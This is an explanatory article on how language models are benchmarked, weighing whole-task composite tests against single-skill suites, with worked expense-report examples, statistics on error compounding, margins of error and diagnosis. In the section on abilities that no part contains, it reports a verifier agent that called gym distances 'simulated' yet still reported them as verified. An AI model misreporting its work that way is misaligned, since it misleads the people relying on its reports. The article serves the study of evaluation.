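# Testing whole tasks or single skills: composite evaluation of language models

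## What language-model benchmarks test and what composite means

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and most current ones also accept images and files. Developers, buyers and governments compare these models largely using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with rules for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks test one component skill at a time, meaning an ability that larger tasks draw on, such as reading the words in a photograph, multiplying two numbers or shortening an article. Composite evaluation gives the model a task that needs several of these skills together and scores the final result. Supporters of whole-task tests think that separate skill scores don't show whether a model can finish a job. Supporters of narrow tests answer that a whole-task score does little to explain why a model failed, and that its reliability depends on the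 judgement used to assign it.

### Items, graders and scores

Each item pairs an input with a condition for success. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls one attempt at an item a "trial" in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and runs several trials per item because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader then decides whether the output passes. The simplest grader is a few lines of code that compare the output with a stored answer. Code grades consistently, but it also rejects good answers that don't match the expected pattern. When many different answers would be acceptable, evaluators use human experts or a second language model, often with a rubric, a list of criteria that may carry different weights. Human experts are slow and expensive. A model may grade the same output differently from run to run, so Anthropic advises checking its grades against those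 of people. The score is usually the share of items that the model passes, or the mean item score if the grader gives partial credit.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from machine-learning conferences and treated each one as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. An evaluator can observe the answers and whether they match, but has to infer the reasoning ability from them. That inference depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure.

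*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a model's capability with a person's height, which can be measured directly. A capability has to be inferred from several indicators, which should correlate in a particular pattern. Two hard mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, should correlate more closely with each other than either does with a geography or history quiz. If all the scores rise and fall together, the label "mathematics" adds little, because the tests may all be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks. "This column measures calculation" is therefore a hypothesis, even if the column is labeled "calculation". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that test AI systems, accordingly tells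 evaluators to define what they want to measure, and what they leave out, before they run any tests.

### Two suites scored skill by skill

A narrow task suite is a set of tests that each cover one component skill and have their own score. NumericBench, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*, covers six abilities with numbers. For arithmetic, the model adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides 12,000 pairs of numbers, and its answers must be correct to two decimal places. For number recognition, it counts the separate numbers in a jumbled string of letters and digits, such as "a243b", which contains one number. Retrieval, comparison and summary questions use lists of numbers, stock prices and weather records, and logical reasoning questions ask for the next number in a sequence. The stock and weather questions come with about 27,000 tokens (word fragments)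 of data. The retrieval, comparison, summary and logical reasoning questions each have eight options, so guessing gets 12.5% right on average.

In NumericBench, "summary" means aggregation, such as counting the days on which a share closed above its opening price or averaging the temperature on humid days. The model writes no prose, so an evaluator would learn almost nothing from the summary column about whether it can summarise a report.

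The original NumericBench results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 41.7% on retrieval from number lists and 11.6% on summary questions about them, slightly worse than guessing. Three undergraduates got all of those questions right. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, ran later models on selected parts of NumericBench. GPT-5.4 scored 84.2% on arithmetic and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71.0%. On one set of number-list questions, the same two models scored 98.3% and 33.9%, respectively. A single numeracy score would have obscured that the gap between them was 13 points on arithmetic and 64 on the number-list questions.

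A benchmark score depends on the model's settings as well as the model itself. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) used its own arithmetic test to compare GPT-5 at maximum and minimum reasoning effort, and counted an answer as right only if the first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right at maximum effort and 14.2% at minimum effort.

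The second suite, *OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), tests how models handle text in images. It extends optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of pictured text into typed text, to eight abilities: recognising text, locating it, doing both at once (spotting), extracting particular facts, parsing tables and charts, calculating, understanding and reasoning. The suite has 10,000 items, 7,400 in English and 2,600 in Chinese, spread over 23 tasks. Grading differs by task. For multiple-choice questions, code checks for an exact match, and for locating text, it measures how much the model's box overlaps the correct one. The results table has a column for each ability and a final column for the average.

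*PolyOCR-Venus* (2026), a report on a family of OCR models, shows how much a score depends on the answer key. It revises OCRBench v2 into OCRBench v2.1, which keeps the same 10,000 items but changes the wording or reference answer of 2,449 of them, 626 of them because the reference was inaccurate or incomplete. The revision also replaces several graders, including one for document parsing that mainly checked the structure of the output and barely checked its words. Scores on v2 and v2.1 are therefore not comparable. The table gives some English results on v2.1.

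| Model | Recognition | Spotting | Extraction | Calculation | Reasoning | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 81.52 | 78.62 | 96.58 | 75.47 | 73.16 | 77.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.21 | 67.45 | 88.55 | 76.73 | 72.46 | 72.92 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.20 | 45.77 | 91.65 | 58.93 | 70.56 | 67.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 72.71 | 0.50 | 92.30 | 49.22 | 72.20 | 56.67 |

Kimi K3 recognises text a little better than GPT-5.6 Sol but calculates much worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite extracts facts as well as any model near it in the table but almost never succeeds at text spotting. Scores are also uneven across skills under the original scoring. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) ranks its own model first in its comparison on the English items, with 65.9 overall, but the model scores 87.7 on extraction and 34.6 on calculation.

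That calculation column also tests reading, because a model has to read the question before it can calculate anything. The column consists of counting pieces of text in an image and answering mathematics questions that Fu and colleagues turned into pictures, together with geometric figures. Neither kind of item is much like adding up a bill.

### An expense report

Suppose an employee has photographed five receipts from a trip: hotel €312.00, train €86.40, taxi €23.50, dinner €71.80 and lunch €14.60. The employer wants a claim form with a total and a short note for the manager who approves claims. Company policy caps dinner at €60. The correct total is €508.30, and a useful note mentions that dinner went €11.80 over the cap. The job needs recognition to read the receipts, calculation to add the amounts and check the cap, and summarisation to write the note. An evaluator could test each skill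 separately or test the whole job at once.

| Test | Model receives | Model returns | Grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition (narrow) | Photograph of one receipt | The text on it | Similarity to a correct transcript, character by character |
| Calculation (narrow) | Five typed amounts | Their sum | Exact match with 508.30 |
| Summarisation (narrow) | A correct claim form and the policy | A three-sentence note | Rubric: gives the total, flags the dinner, invents nothing |
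| Expense report (composite) | Five photographs and the policy | A claim form and a note | Correct total on the form, and a note that meets the same rubric |

The narrow tests give the model clean inputs. The calculation test starts from receipts that have already been read correctly, and the summarisation test starts from a completed form. In the composite task, the model works from its own earlier results.

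Suppose it misreads the taxi fare as €28.50. A common recognition grader computes one minus the number of single-character corrections divided by the length of the longer text. On a receipt of 250 characters, one wrong digit gives 1 − 1/250, or 0.996. *PolyOCR-Venus* describes a similar case, in which a model misreads 18,650 as 18,850 in a financial document of 1,000 characters and still scores 0.999. In the composite task, the same taxi fare error gives a total of €513.30, so the claim is wrong even though the addition is correct and the note reads well. A narrow test could also catch the error if its grader required the exact amount.

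### Composite tasks and composite indices

The word "composite" has two senses that are easily confused. A composite task is a single test item that a model can complete only by combining several skills, as in the expense report. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase this way. So does *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of office and business work, which separates "atomic capabilities" such as following instructions from "composite skills" such as analysing data and producing a file with the results.

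A composite index is one number computed from the scores of many separate tests. The average column in OCRBench v2 is a composite index, and it would still be one if every item tested a single skill. A model that misread only the taxi receipt would average above 0.99 on the three narrow expense tests but fail the composite task.

"Holistic" also has both senses. Fu and colleagues call OCRBench v2 holistic because it brings 23 tasks into one framework, and in HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, the word refers to breadth of coverage. Researchers who study systems that carry out long jobs also use it for examining a whole piece of work, including the steps that led to the result. The dispute between whole-task and narrow testing is mainly about composite tasks, which someone could want while rejecting every index, or the reverse.

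Whether a task counts as composite depends on how finely one divides the skills. To count the days on which a share closed above its opening price, a model must find the right rows, compare pairs of prices and keep a tally. Li and colleagues nevertheless file the question under one ability. No natural list of component skills would settle such cases, so an evaluator has to state the list. For the expense report, the list is recognition, calculation and summarisation.

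A benchmark can also target a composite ability without using composite tasks. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined their target as a set of sub-abilities, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a user's request. More than half therefore targeted a composite ability without using complete real-world tasks. Some of these will still have included composite tasks, because a simulated task, such as shopping on a mock website, can also combine skills. The review covers papers published up to 2024, before much of the recent work on longer tasks.

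### One call or several stages

Narrow and composite describe tests, while monolithic and decomposed describe the systems being tested. A monolithic system produces the finished answer in one model call. Given the five photographs and the policy, it returns the form and the note. A decomposed pipeline splits the job into stages, each with its own call or tool. For example, one call turns the photographs into a typed list of amounts, a spreadsheet formula adds them up, and another call writes the note from the completed form.

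An interface is a point where one stage hands its output to the next. In this pipeline the interfaces are the typed list and the completed form. An accountant can check the list before the later stages run, which the monolithic system does not allow. But if the list has room only for amounts, a handwritten remark on the dinner receipt that two clients were present never reaches the note. Either system can take the composite task, because the grader sees only the form and the note.

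### From single answers to finished work

Benchmarks have moved some way towards whole jobs as models have improved. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) begins its history with GLUE, which in 2018 combined nine English-language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Models soon passed the human score on it, and broader collections followed, such as BIG-bench, to which 442 researchers contributed 204 tasks. Most tests of that period took one prompt and graded one reply. Evaluators now increasingly test agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools, files or a computer. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a reported fault in a real software project and passes the repair only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. *SQBench* includes work in finance, healthcare and public administration under the rules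 of each field, and OpenAI's GDPval sets tasks modelled on what professionals deliver. Grading has had to change too. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the grader checks the airline's database for the reservation instead of relying on the agent's closing message that the flight is booked.

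## The case for testing whole tasks

Four arguments support the move towards whole jobs. Each has its own premise, and a reader could accept one and reject the others.

### Errors multiply

When a task succeeds only if every step is right, small error rates per step compound into a large chance of failure. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the others, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it gets three steps right about 86% of the time and ten steps right about 60% of the time. Even at 99% per step, as Wang, Wen and colleagues point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps.

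The derivation in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) assumes that steps fail independently and that the answer is right if and only if every step is, so a model can't recover from a mistake. Real tasks often violate both assumptions, which helps the model in some cases but not others.

Errors with a shared cause can make a job more reliable than the product rule suggests. Suppose a model misreads 5% of receipts. If the misreadings are independent, it reads all five receipts in an expense claim correctly about 77% of the time. But if they all come from employees whose phones have scratched lenses, and the model misreads every receipt in those employees' claims, it reads 95% of claims perfectly. In the worst case, no claim contains more than one misread receipt, and the model reads only 75% of claims perfectly. For ten steps at 95% each, the success rate can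 be anywhere from 50% to 95%, so the step scores alone can't determine how often the model will finish the job.

The length of a job is also a shared cause, but it has the opposite effect. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt appeared to account for most of the drop.

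Larger models can also lose accuracy when questions are combined. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when each was asked alone, then put several into one prompt. With ten graduate-level science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points of accuracy. They scored each question separately, so independent errors would have left the accuracy unchanged. The open models, whose reasoning they could measure, reasoned less about each question as the prompt grew, and questions that needed long reasoning were affected most. Accuracy did not fall on two sets of easy questions.

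Repairing errors during a run also raises the odds of success. Wang and colleagues consider a hypothetical 100-step run in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Without repair, the run ends free of errors about 5% of the time, as the product rule predicts. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of fixing an uncorrected error, this rises to about 60%. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed a million steps by splitting the work into the smallest possible pieces, catching errors locally and taking votes among answers. Under the product rule, it would have had practically no chance of doing so at 99.9% accuracy per step.

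Errors can also make later errors more likely, which makes repair harder. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this decline.

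Ord applied the rule to time instead of steps in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute that a task would take a person, its success rate halves each time the task length grows by a fixed amount, the half-life. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that success rates plotted against task length cannot establish this. Suppose that some tasks are easy for an agent and others hard, each with its own constant risk. Success falls quickly with length on the hard tasks and slowly on the easy ones, so the average curve flattens as if the risk were declining within each task.

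The product rule is therefore only a baseline. It shows that a model can score high on each step and still often fail the whole task, but measuring the actual failure rate requires running the task from start to finish.

### Abilities that no part contains

Multiplication would matter less if models became nearly perfect at every part. The argument from integration would still hold, because its premise is that some decisions arise only when the parts come together. In the expense report, the model has to realise that the dinner needs checking against the policy, carry the €11.80 overspend into the note, and notice if the fare it read from the taxi receipt doesn't fit the other figures on the receipt. The narrow tests supply clean inputs and leave these decisions out.

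*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) formalizes this point. It treats a task as a network of skill uses, each taking an input and producing an output. If the combined task leads the model into situations that single-skill tasks never contain, a low error rate on the single skills puts no upper limit on the error rate in those situations. A model may still handle the new situations well, so the argument also needs evidence that models go wrong there.

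Some of that evidence concerns choosing which part of the input to work on. In *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026), audio models had to use a cue in a recording to select the right stretch of speech and transcribe it. As the speech became clearer relative to the background, two of the models did better when tested on transcription alone but worse on the combined task, because the background sound that served as the cue had become fainter.

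*Less Is More* (2026) tested chatbots that answer questions about program code. An agent that used tools, running on the Qwen 72B model, answered 25.0% of questions correctly, while another method in the study answered 58.3% correctly. The agent picked tools that returned large, partly relevant results and then reasoned wrongly about them, or it kept calling tools without settling on an answer. Occasionally it got the right intermediate result but misinterpreted it in the final answer, which is a failure to carry information between steps. The paper suggests that compounding errors fit the data, since 90% accuracy per step over the average of 4.8 steps would give about 59%. But the agent scored only 25%, which compounding alone would produce only if accuracy per step were about 75%.

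To study whether agents notice earlier mistakes, Wang and colleagues had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure surfaced, but agents acted on it in only 7. In one run, a verifier remarked that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Wang and colleagues compared Claude's judgements with those of human annotators in 88 runs, and in 59% of these Claude placed the original error within one step of the step the annotators had marked as decisive. They report no such check of Claude's judgements about overlooked evidence. The sample also leaves out runs that succeeded because an agent spotted a mistake in time, so it doesn't show how often agents overlook evidence in general.

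If defenders of narrow tests added one for each of these abilities, the new tests would already be small composite tasks. A test of carrying information needs at least two steps, and a test of noticing mistakes needs an earlier step that went wrong.

### The claim concerns finished work

A test should match the conclusion people want to draw from it. An employer who lets a model handle expense claims wants to know whether it will get them right, and a recognition score is only indirect evidence of that.

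Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) make this argument about everyday requests in *When Instructions Multiply*. They say a bare request for a summary has limited practical value until the user adds requirements such as a length limit or bullet points, and the result has to meet all of them. They gave ten models writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions and used code to check whether each instruction was followed. The models followed most instructions individually, but the share of responses that followed every instruction fell steeply as the number of instructions rose. Scoring each instruction separately therefore overstated how often a user would get everything requested, though both measures ranked the models in the same order.

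Sinha and colleagues add an economic version of the argument. Under the product rule, a model with accuracy p per step completes half its tasks when they are ln 0.5 / ln p steps long. That is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The last improvement raises the score on a narrow benchmark by less than one point, yet it makes the jobs the model can finish ten times as long. If a model's value depends on the length of those jobs, short tests understate progress. They can also overstate a model's reliability. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) projects average success of 42% on tasks of 8 steps and 24% on tasks of 100, and argues that common benchmarks sample the part of the curve before success collapses. The paper extrapolates these figures from measured reliability per step, so they share the weaknesses of the product rule.

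How much this argument matters depends on how people use models. Someone who wants only a transcript, or who checks every intermediate result before going on, is relying on single skills, so a narrow score is the right evidence for them. A whole-task benchmark can also mislead if its grader passes work that a user would reject. METR, an AI evaluation group, has studied this problem by examining whether maintainers would merge code that passes automated tests.

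### Single-skill tests already mix skills

The last argument is against testing single skills. It starts from the premise that a benchmark's name doesn't determine which abilities a model uses to pass it. For example, the calculation column of OCRBench v2 obviously tests reading too. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) looked for less obvious cases by examining the models' internals.

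They began with ten abilities adapted from a theory of human intelligence, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of details from a passage. For each ability they had a model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They then estimated which of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, mattered most for answering those questions. They set the top 1.024% to zero, counting only weights in the layers that process each word separately, and ran the damaged model on ten well-known benchmarks. The ability impact score is the accuracy lost, divided by the original model's margin over guessing:

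(original accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

A score near 1 means that the benchmark depends heavily on the ability, and a negative score means that the model did better without it. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 77.3% of problems. Without the weights for quantitative reasoning it solved 74.2%, an impact score of about 0.04. Without those for recalling details of a passage it solved 73.5%, a score of about 0.05, so by this measure GSM8K depended slightly more on recalling details than on quantitative reasoning.

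| Benchmark | Usual label | Abilities on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depended most |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematics | Long-term knowledge, relations between things in a text |
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | Reasoning about time, commonsense and causal reasoning |
| ARC-Challenge | Reasoning | Analogy, inferring rules from examples |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense knowledge | Inferring rules from examples |
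| HumanEval | Writing code | Relations between things in a text |

All ten benchmarks drew on several abilities, and benchmarks with similar labels drew on different mixtures. The two coding benchmarks had the largest impact scores, and one of them depended on almost every ability. Removing some abilities raised accuracy on LogiQA by one or two points, perhaps because the model otherwise uses outside knowledge instead of reasoning from the premises.

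Ten experts matched sample questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time, which supports the labels. But the method is crude. The GSM8K effects above are small, and when Kim and colleagues zeroed weights throughout the network, the model produced incoherent text. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. The profiles also agreed only partly across models, with an average similarity of 0.64, where 1 means identical.

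Studies using other methods support the same conclusion. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rated what the items in 20 benchmarks demand, and concluded that averaging scores from benchmarks grouped under one capability produces "highly confounded results". *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the MATH benchmark in which an overall score of 54% hid topic scores ranging from 27% to 74%.

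These findings also suggest that it is hard to list every skill a composite task requires. Someone listing the skills for GSM8K would probably write "arithmetic" and overlook recall. If the list for the expense report omits knowing how foreign receipts mark tax, a model could pass every listed test and still fail the report. The evaluator might then blame the model's ability to combine skills when the model lacked one of the skills it needed.

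A longer list would not fully solve the problem. The ten abilities in *Benchmark Profiling* overlap by design, as human abilities do, according to its appendix. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) merged the closest of its abilities after finding that demanding test items tend to need many at once, which left little basis for telling them apart. Profiles also differ between models, so a list that suits one model may not suit another.

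### What the case predicts

One prediction is that models should fail whole tasks whose parts they pass. The product rule already predicts some of these failures, so the case for whole-task testing depends on a failure rate higher than the multiplied narrow scores imply. If the two rates matched across many kinds of work, evaluators could multiply the narrow scores instead of testing whole tasks. Composition-gap experiments such as CrossEval, which tests capabilities alone and in combination, provide evidence on this prediction. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a gap in 33–48% of its families of mathematics problems, partly because of grading errors.

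If the case for testing whole tasks is right, a buyer who chooses the model with the best narrow scores should also often find that another model does the job better. The matching rankings in the study by Harada and colleagues count against a strong version of this claim, at least for following instructions. If narrow tests usually ranked models in the same order as finished work did, they would still overstate how often the work is right, but they would be good enough for choosing between models.

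## The case for testing one skill at a time

A buyer can often settle for a ranking of models, but a developer trying to improve a system needs to know which part is failing. Defenders of narrow tests can accept that models that pass tests of each skill often fail the whole task, but still object that a failed task does not show what to fix.

### Finding the fault

Suppose the grader rejects an expense claim because the total reads €513.30 instead of €508.30. The model may have misread the taxi fare, or it may have read all five receipts correctly and added them incorrectly. The claim gets the same failing mark in both cases, although a misreading calls for sharper photographs or a better image model, and an addition error calls for a spreadsheet formula.

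Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) make this argument about agents that write software in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*. A coding agent is a model inside a harness, the program that supplies its prompts, tools and files and decides when to retry. Most coding benchmarks give the model and harness a single combined score. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands, nine harnesses running Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 79.8%. The model was the same each time, yet people read such scores as properties of the model. If one component is faulty, a single score doesn't show developers which one, so they have to swap components one at a time on tasks that can take hours.

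For this reason, programmers long ago adopted unit tests, which check one function, and integration tests, which check that functions work together. Gorinova and colleagues want the same for agents. Their own system includes a suite of software tests that the agent's code must pass, and they evaluate that suite by mutation testing, which plants bugs in a program and counts how many the tests catch. This measures one component, the test suite, without running the agent on a task.

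They ask for component scores in addition to whole-task scores. They answer the objection that testing every component costs too much by arguing that crediting improvements to the wrong component costs more, but they give no figures. They also don't report an experiment in which component tests located a fault faster than whole-task runs did. The spread of scores on the leaderboard shows that something other than the model matters a great deal, but not that component tests would have identified it.

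Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, come closer to showing this for agents that operate websites. They listed 97 types of control found on modern web pages, such as date pickers, sliders and filterable tables, and built 30 tasks for each, 2,910 in all. In one task, the page has three similar small tables, and the agent must filter the one named Invoices to show late payments in euros, then click that table's "Apply" button. Code checks the final state of the page. The tasks are short, taking a person a median of two steps.

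The results show quite precisely where agents are weak. People can finish nine of the control types in one or two steps, yet agents pass them less than 60% of the time. Agents resized table columns correctly in 24.4% of attempts and moved the divider between two panes correctly in 38.3%. Guan and colleagues automatically sorted 8,864 failed runs into categories. In the largest, with 20.2% of the runs, the agent engaged the right slider or meter but could not work out how far to move it. A developer who saw only that an agent had failed to book a trip might have tried to improve its understanding of instructions, which was usually not the problem with the sliders. How an agent sees the page also matters. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of tasks when it received a text list of the page's elements along with the screenshot, but 48.9% when it had only the screenshot and had to click by coordinates.

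Even here, the diagnosis depends on how failures are labelled. Guan and colleagues also had a language model label the 2,752 failed runs of a single agent model. It attributed 31.6% of them to choosing the wrong target, compared with 11.2% in the automatic labelling of five models' failures. Part of the difference comes from the different sets of runs. The labels used for the single model also had no category for misjudging a slider, so those failures had to be put in other categories.

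It is also unclear how much these weaknesses matter to longer jobs. Guan and colleagues calculate that five controls at 80% reliability each imply about 33% success on a workflow that needs all five. Like any product-rule figure, this is a baseline rather than the ceiling they call it, and an agent might avoid a difficult control altogether, for instance by typing a date instead of picking it from a calendar. They leave checking whether component scores predict success on whole workflows to future work. Until someone does this, a developer who improves an agent's use of sliders can only guess how many more bookings will go through.

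### Few tasks, wide margins

Whole tasks are also expensive, so benchmarks tend to contain few of them, and a small sample gives an imprecise score. If a model's success rate is p and an evaluator tries it on n independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error on either side of the score is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a 50% success rate, a test with 50 tasks has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 50), or about 14 percentage points. A score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 64%. With 1,000 items, the margin is about 3 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

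Testing whole tasks can be slow and expensive. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 77 long command-line tasks, an average task took 262 model calls and 94 minutes and cost $48.40 across the models tested.

| Tasks | Margin at 50% success | Cost at $48.40 per task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | $2,420 |
| 77 | ±11.2 points | $3,727 |
| 300 | ±5.7 points | $14,520 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | $48,400 |

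Running all 77 tasks cost about $285 with the cheapest model and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, the strongest. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, 1,000 tasks would cost nearly $400,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) explains that agents are expensive to run because every step requires at least one model call and a task can take dozens of steps. Even SWE-bench Verified, one of the cheaper agent benchmarks per task, costs several hundred dollars per pass, and a developer may want dozens of passes while building a system.

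The cost argument is much weaker for shorter jobs. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which tests agents on websites, reports costs of $166 to about $800 for 300 tasks, depending on the model and harness. At about $0.55 to $2.67 per task, most developers could afford to run 1,000 of them.

The formula also usually understates the uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, according to Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, who say it suits benchmarks with thousands. For example, if a model passes 50 tasks out of 50, the formula gives a margin of zero, yet a model that fails 6% of the time would pass all 50 in about one run out of 22.

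Repeating the tasks removes only some of the uncertainty in a score. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes variation between tasks from variation between repeated attempts at the same task, and more attempts reduce only the second kind. Suppose a model always passes 25 of the 50 tasks and always fails the rest. Ten runs would each give exactly 50%, but the margin of error for new tasks of the same sort would still be about 14 points. According to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), many agent benchmarks report one run per agent and no interval.

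Finding out only which of two systems is better may take fewer tasks, because both can attempt the same ones. If two systems with success rates near 50% each attempt 50 different tasks, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 20 percentage points. If they attempt the same 50 tasks and get different results on only one in five, the margin falls to about 12 points.

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public records of completed benchmarks, revealing the tasks a few at a time, to see when partial results supported the same verdict on two systems as the full set. Huang counted a partial run as sufficient if it reached the wrong verdict at most 5% of the time in either direction, covered the benchmark's task groups, and left no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided. For AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps,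 15% of the tasks were enough. The customer-service benchmark tau-bench needed 25%, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, needed 90%. SWE-bench Lite, another set of software repairs, did not qualify even at 95%. A small set of whole tasks can therefore settle some comparisons, but its size alone is not enough to tell which ones. Huang also judged partial runs against the full benchmark's verdict, which has sampling error of its own.

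Narrow suites also need many tasks per skill to give precise scores for each one. ComponentBench's overall scores have margins of error of at most 1.9 points because each is based on 2,910 tasks. But a developer looking for a fault wants the score for one type of control, and with 30 tasks per type, the margin for a model scoring 50% is about 18 points. Short tasks make a large enough suite affordable, which is the real cost advantage of narrow tests. However, a precise score for one skill wouldn't make an employer any surer that a model can handle expense claims.

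### Claims no wider than the test

A benchmark can also be large and precise and still not support the claims people make about it. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare benchmarks of general ability to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that claims to show everything in the world, but whose door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that every dataset is finite, and that somebody chose its contents at a particular time and place for a particular purpose. "Language understanding" has no such limits. Success on the dataset is evidence about tasks like those in it, however many tasks it includes.

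They support this with the histories of two influential benchmarks. The team behind GLUE, a collection of nine English-language tasks from 2018, started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. No theory of language understanding guided the choice, and the result barely covered negation or how context changes what a speaker means. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, was meant to cover the world of objects, but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Despite such limits, Microsoft called it a milestone "toward general AI" when its DeBERTa model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, in 2021.

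Averaging across tests is also a problem because the same score can mean different things on different tests, a point Raji and colleagues take from the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for sorting irises, but a program that identifies mushrooms for people to eat needs 99% or more. A five-point gain isn't equivalent in the two cases, even though both scores are percentages and easy to average.

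The claim that no finite test can measure a general ability is too strong if taken literally. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a thousand because they have a list of voters to sample from, and a thousand sums can tell an evaluator a lot about sums in general. But nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so evaluators can't sample from it at random and instead use whatever tasks are convenient. A defender of general benchmarks could still reply that if scores on very different tests rise and fall together, a handful of tests does provide information about the untested tasks. How much it provides is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for tasks that look little like any existing test.

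The work of Raji and colleagues is often useful to defenders of narrow tests, but their recommendations don't fully support either side. They want benchmarks for "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks", and the expense report is as concrete and well-scoped as any arithmetic quiz. For studying broader abilities, they suggest systematic test suites, error analysis and ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see what changes. Their argument counts against a whole-task benchmark advertised as a measure of real-world work in general, and equally against a column of geometry questions labeled "calculation".

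### Revealing the steps one at a time

Supporters of whole-task tests argue that these tests can also help locate the cause of a failure. An evaluator can keep the task whole but give the model the answers to some of its steps, a method called scaffolding after the temporary support that teachers give learners. If a model fails a task but succeeds once it has the result of step two, the problem is probably in the first two steps.

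*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) automates this. In its example, taken from GSM8K, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest for $2 each. The problem is to find how much she earns per day. A strong "teacher" model, GPT-OSS-120B, first divides the problem into steps and solves each one. It then rewrites the question several times, each time adding one more of those answers to the story.

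| Version | Facts in the question | Work left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 eggs laid, 3 eaten, 4 baked, $2 each | Add, subtract, multiply |
| One step revealed | 16 eggs laid, 7 used, $2 each | Subtract, multiply |
| Two steps revealed | 9 eggs left to sell, $2 each | Multiply |

The last step stays hidden because its answer is the answer to the whole problem, so a problem with K steps yields K − 1 easier versions.

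A wrong intermediate answer would mislead every model tested on it, so An and colleagues next have the teacher attempt all the rewritten versions of each problem. They keep a problem only if the teacher gets every version right. They then group similar steps and have the teacher name the skills involved, so that they can add up results across problems.

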